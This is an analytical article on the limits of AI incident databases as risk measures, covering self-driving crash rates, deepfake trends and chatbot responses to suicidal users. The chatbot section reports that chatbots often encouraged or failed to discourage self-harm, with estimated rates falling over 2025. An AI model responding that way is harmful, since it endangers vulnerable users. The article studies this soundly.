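In April 2026 McGregor co-wrote two papers on how far incident counts track risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the AI Incident Database with official crash records and then studies deepfakes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, estimate whether particular harms are growing faster than the use of the AI systems involved. Both papers argue that a count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

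count = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the amount of use that gives harm a chance to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is harm per unit of exposure, and reporting propensity is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. These invented numbers give three ways for a count to double:

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Count |
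|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if AI becomes more dangerous | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, if people use it more | 250 million | 8 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2, if use and reporting both grow | 200 million | 5 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

In the last row each use is half as dangerous as before and total harm hasn't changed, yet the count has doubled.

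The same arithmetic applies to the 55% rise in the first-published counts from 2024 to 2025. Assuming the database recorded the same share of incidents in both years, the harm rate fell by about 22% if AI use doubled (1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78), and rose by about 29% if use grew by 20%. Nobody can tell from the count alone which case is closer to what happened.

Reporting propensity can change quickly because small changes at several steps multiply. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and the database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and get it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half the cases pass at each step, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If the pass rate at each step then rises from 50% to 55%, the count rises by 77% with no change in harm.

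Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, calls the lack of exposure data the "denominator problem" in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026). He gives hiring as an example. Almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output of an AI model, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit during which a model was running. Each choice gives a different harm rate for the same injuries. Santoro advises the project that connects the AI Incident Database with the research groups behind these papers, so his paper isn't independent support for theirs.

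### Self-driving cars and California's collision reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. These reports give researchers measures of harm and exposure that don't depend on news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares them with 75 incidents from the database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. The collision records overlap with the incidents from January 2019. The researchers give the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months.

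The database had between zero and four incidents in each of those months, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. The incident count therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in collisions (0.123 squared). Slow news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because shifting the series by two months, which gave the best match, raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

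The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how high the count is relative to its average and whether it has been rising over three months. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

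That result somewhat understates the database's performance. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which puts those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The California series never enters that phase, so the two could not agree in those months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, so agreement was better than chance but still poor.

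The two series also differ in scope, since the incidents come from many places and the collisions from one state. The 75 incidents include Tesla crashes, which the researchers later set aside because a human was supervising the car, and a 2017 case about the Waze navigation app and a wildfire. With so few incidents a month, even a fair sample of collisions would follow the full record only loosely. So the test is good evidence against reading monthly changes in the database as changes in crashes, but weaker evidence about yearly totals for all kinds of AI.

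One example shows the mismatch without relying on these statistics. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Cruise's collisions in California's records, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But the database's count of self-driving incidents rose slightly, which the researchers attribute to the surge in news coverage.

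### Incidents per mile

The researchers had California mileage for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state. The database has 39 self-driving incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers write that this suggests "deployment growth, not increasing risk, drives observed incident counts".

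The evidence for this is weaker than the wording implies. The fall has a p-value of 0.274, so if the true rate had not changed, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

Mengesha and colleagues have better evidence that self-driving cars are getting safer per mile. US federal regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate from industry figures that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

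The mileage is uncertain. The 2025 estimate depends on what share of all autonomous miles Waymo, the largest operator, drove, and the researchers average two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone gives between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles in 2025, so the rate falls either way. But an April 2026 version of the paper estimated 78 million miles for 2024 and 156 million for 2025, with slightly fewer crashes, which implies that the rate fell by only 7%.

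McGregor told the NIST workshop in May that autonomous cars are getting safer per mile while companies deploy them more widely. Crash reports and mileage give some support, at least for this technology, to McGregor's 2025 statement that AI systems get safer each year. The April version found four matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for each year, even though crash reports nearly doubled.

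### Deepfakes without a denominator

Nobody keeps an official count of deepfakes, so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* relies on substitutes to analyze 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To represent exposure, the researchers added up the stars on eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Each star loses half its weight every two years. Worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" represent media attention. The researchers predicted the number of incidents each month from both measures and a smooth trend over time, then looked for sudden shifts in the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

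The researchers found a break in March 2022, after which incidents averaged above the predictions for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023. They conclude that the underlying risk rose about a year before the count showed it.

The March 2022 date for the main break is uncertain. When the researchers varied how quickly a star's weight declines, the break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. A finer division of the same period puts the jump in January 2023, when the raw count also rose. The researchers link the March 2022 break to the release of tools such as Roop, but in their list of tools they write that Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023.

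GitHub stars are also a poor measure of exposure. They reflect interest in software rather than the number of deepfakes people make with it, and they miss commercial apps and chatbots such as Grok. Stars probably also rise with publicity, which makes it hard to separate use from attention. Google searches are a more natural measure of attention, but their effect is uncertain. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents (p = 0.121). The researchers concede that no adjustment can fully separate a real spread of deepfakes from contributors searching harder for them during a boom.

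The large change is easy to see without the model. The database had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards, and more reporting alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. The model is less helpful for recent changes. From February to September 2025 the count reached its highest level, 13.2 a month, while the adjusted figure fell back to about its historical average. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes became less risky or the star count grew faster than the incidents.

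### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also estimate how often chatbots in the US encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They start from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They apply that share to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots, which grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They take the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests of its models, which they read as showing about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

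| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations (total harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

Total harm grew by two-thirds even though the average conversation became much safer. The researchers call this pattern "Mitigating", as opposed to "Escalating", in which exposure and the harm rate both rise.

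The researchers give "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. They assume that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by about 1.5, which makes a fall in the harm rate roughly 85% likely. Their method then moves some of the weight to "Unclassifiable" because the direction is uncertain, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the harm rate fell.

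The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The 2024 harm rate of 0.60 is the assumed share of bad responses, and the fall in 2025 is OpenAI's reported improvement applied to every company's chatbots. OpenAI ran the tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fall short of the company's standards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports a smaller improvement. Experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If the share of bad responses had only halved from August 2025, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations that year, and the harm rate would have been a little over 0.4,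 still about 30% below the 2024 rate.

The yearly totals also don't show a fall in the second half of 2025. Based on the researchers' own inputs, harmful conversations reached roughly 600,000 in July and dropped to about 125,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

The April version of the paper classed the same question as "Escalating". It measured exposure as the number of Americans who use chatbots for emotional support, estimated at 64 million in 2024 and 88 million in 2025. It measured harm using matching entries in the OECD monitor, which represented at most 17 harms in 2024 and at least 100,000 in 2025. The answer changed because the researchers chose a different denominator and different sources. Santoro describes the same difficulty in hospitals. The later version is more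 convincing because it measures harm and exposure in the same unit, conversations.

### One entry, thousands of harms

The OECD figure jumped so far because a single entry can stand for any number of harms, as the AI Incident Database's one record for Grok's images does. The later version of the paper found 12 matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries account for almost all of these. One concerns users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of chatbot personas that seem designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Even the upper figure is under 3% of the 4 million harmful conversations the researchers estimate for that year.

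Many entries can also reflect very few harms. In the later version, the researchers found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots and suicide, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out. This works only if the recorded share of harms stays the same, and Atherton's comments about growing media scrutiny suggest that it hasn't. The researchers' own examples allow a rough check:

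| Harm | Change in recorded incidents, 2024 to 2025 | Change in another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes | None (4 in both years, AI Incident Database) | Federal crash reports up 90% |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Nearly 10 times as many (8 to 77, OECD monitor) | Estimated harmful conversations up 67% |
| Deepfake investment scams | Up 62% (13 to 21, AI Incident Database) | FBI complaints of investment fraud up about 52% |

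The recorded share seems to have fallen by almost half for self-driving crashes, risen nearly sixfold for chatbots and self-harm, and hardly changed for investment scams. These comparisons are crude because the incident numbers are small, the chatbot entries include duplicates, and the FBI figure covers investment fraud of every kind. Still, the bias seems to change over time, and in different directions for different types of harm. A yearly total across all these types could therefore be wrong in either direction, and it will also change when journalists shift their attention between types.

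Even where the count seems to track harm, the harm rate can be unknown. The researchers leave deepfake investment scams unclassified because nobody knows how many attempts people receive. They suspect attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting the scams.

### What the counts can still contribute

Mengesha and colleagues use the number of recorded incidents as a lower bound and rule out estimates of harm that fall below it, which works provided the allegations are true. The bound seldom affects their results now because the database records far fewer incidents than the estimated total, but it would matter more if reporting improved. For harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report, they recommend surveys and company data instead.

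In the scheme of *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, one well-documented case is enough to move a new kind of harm out of "no evidenced occurrence", and regulators can then start watching for more cases.

Under the paper's proposal, expert panels would decide the later phases, much as health agencies declared phases of the Covid-19 pandemic despite unreliable case counts. To show that this could work for AI, the researchers read the database's reports on self-driving cars instead of just counting them. They identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the points when risk changed, and they argue that risk was greatest between the two Cruise dates. This is a sensible use of the reports, but it wasn't a real test, because the researchers convened no panel and already knew both the history and the official figures.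 At the NIST workshop, McGregor said that estimating the current level of harm from incomplete data is possible but "super hard".

Researchers outside the project have made a similar criticism of the totals. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents from the database and concluded that they are not a representative sample of AI harm, largely because of biases in news coverage and submissions that the editors acknowledge. The researchers add that incident data in general "typically reflects reporting behaviour more than occurrence". For example, seven of the incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and the researchers suspect this number may be high because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

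They also accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim, because news articles rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to learn from. They find more value in its record of how people respond to harm. After fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, news reports covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and lawmakers. When a large technology company had both built and deployed the system, there was often little or no formal response. Researchers can learn from comparing these responses even if the database misses most incidents.
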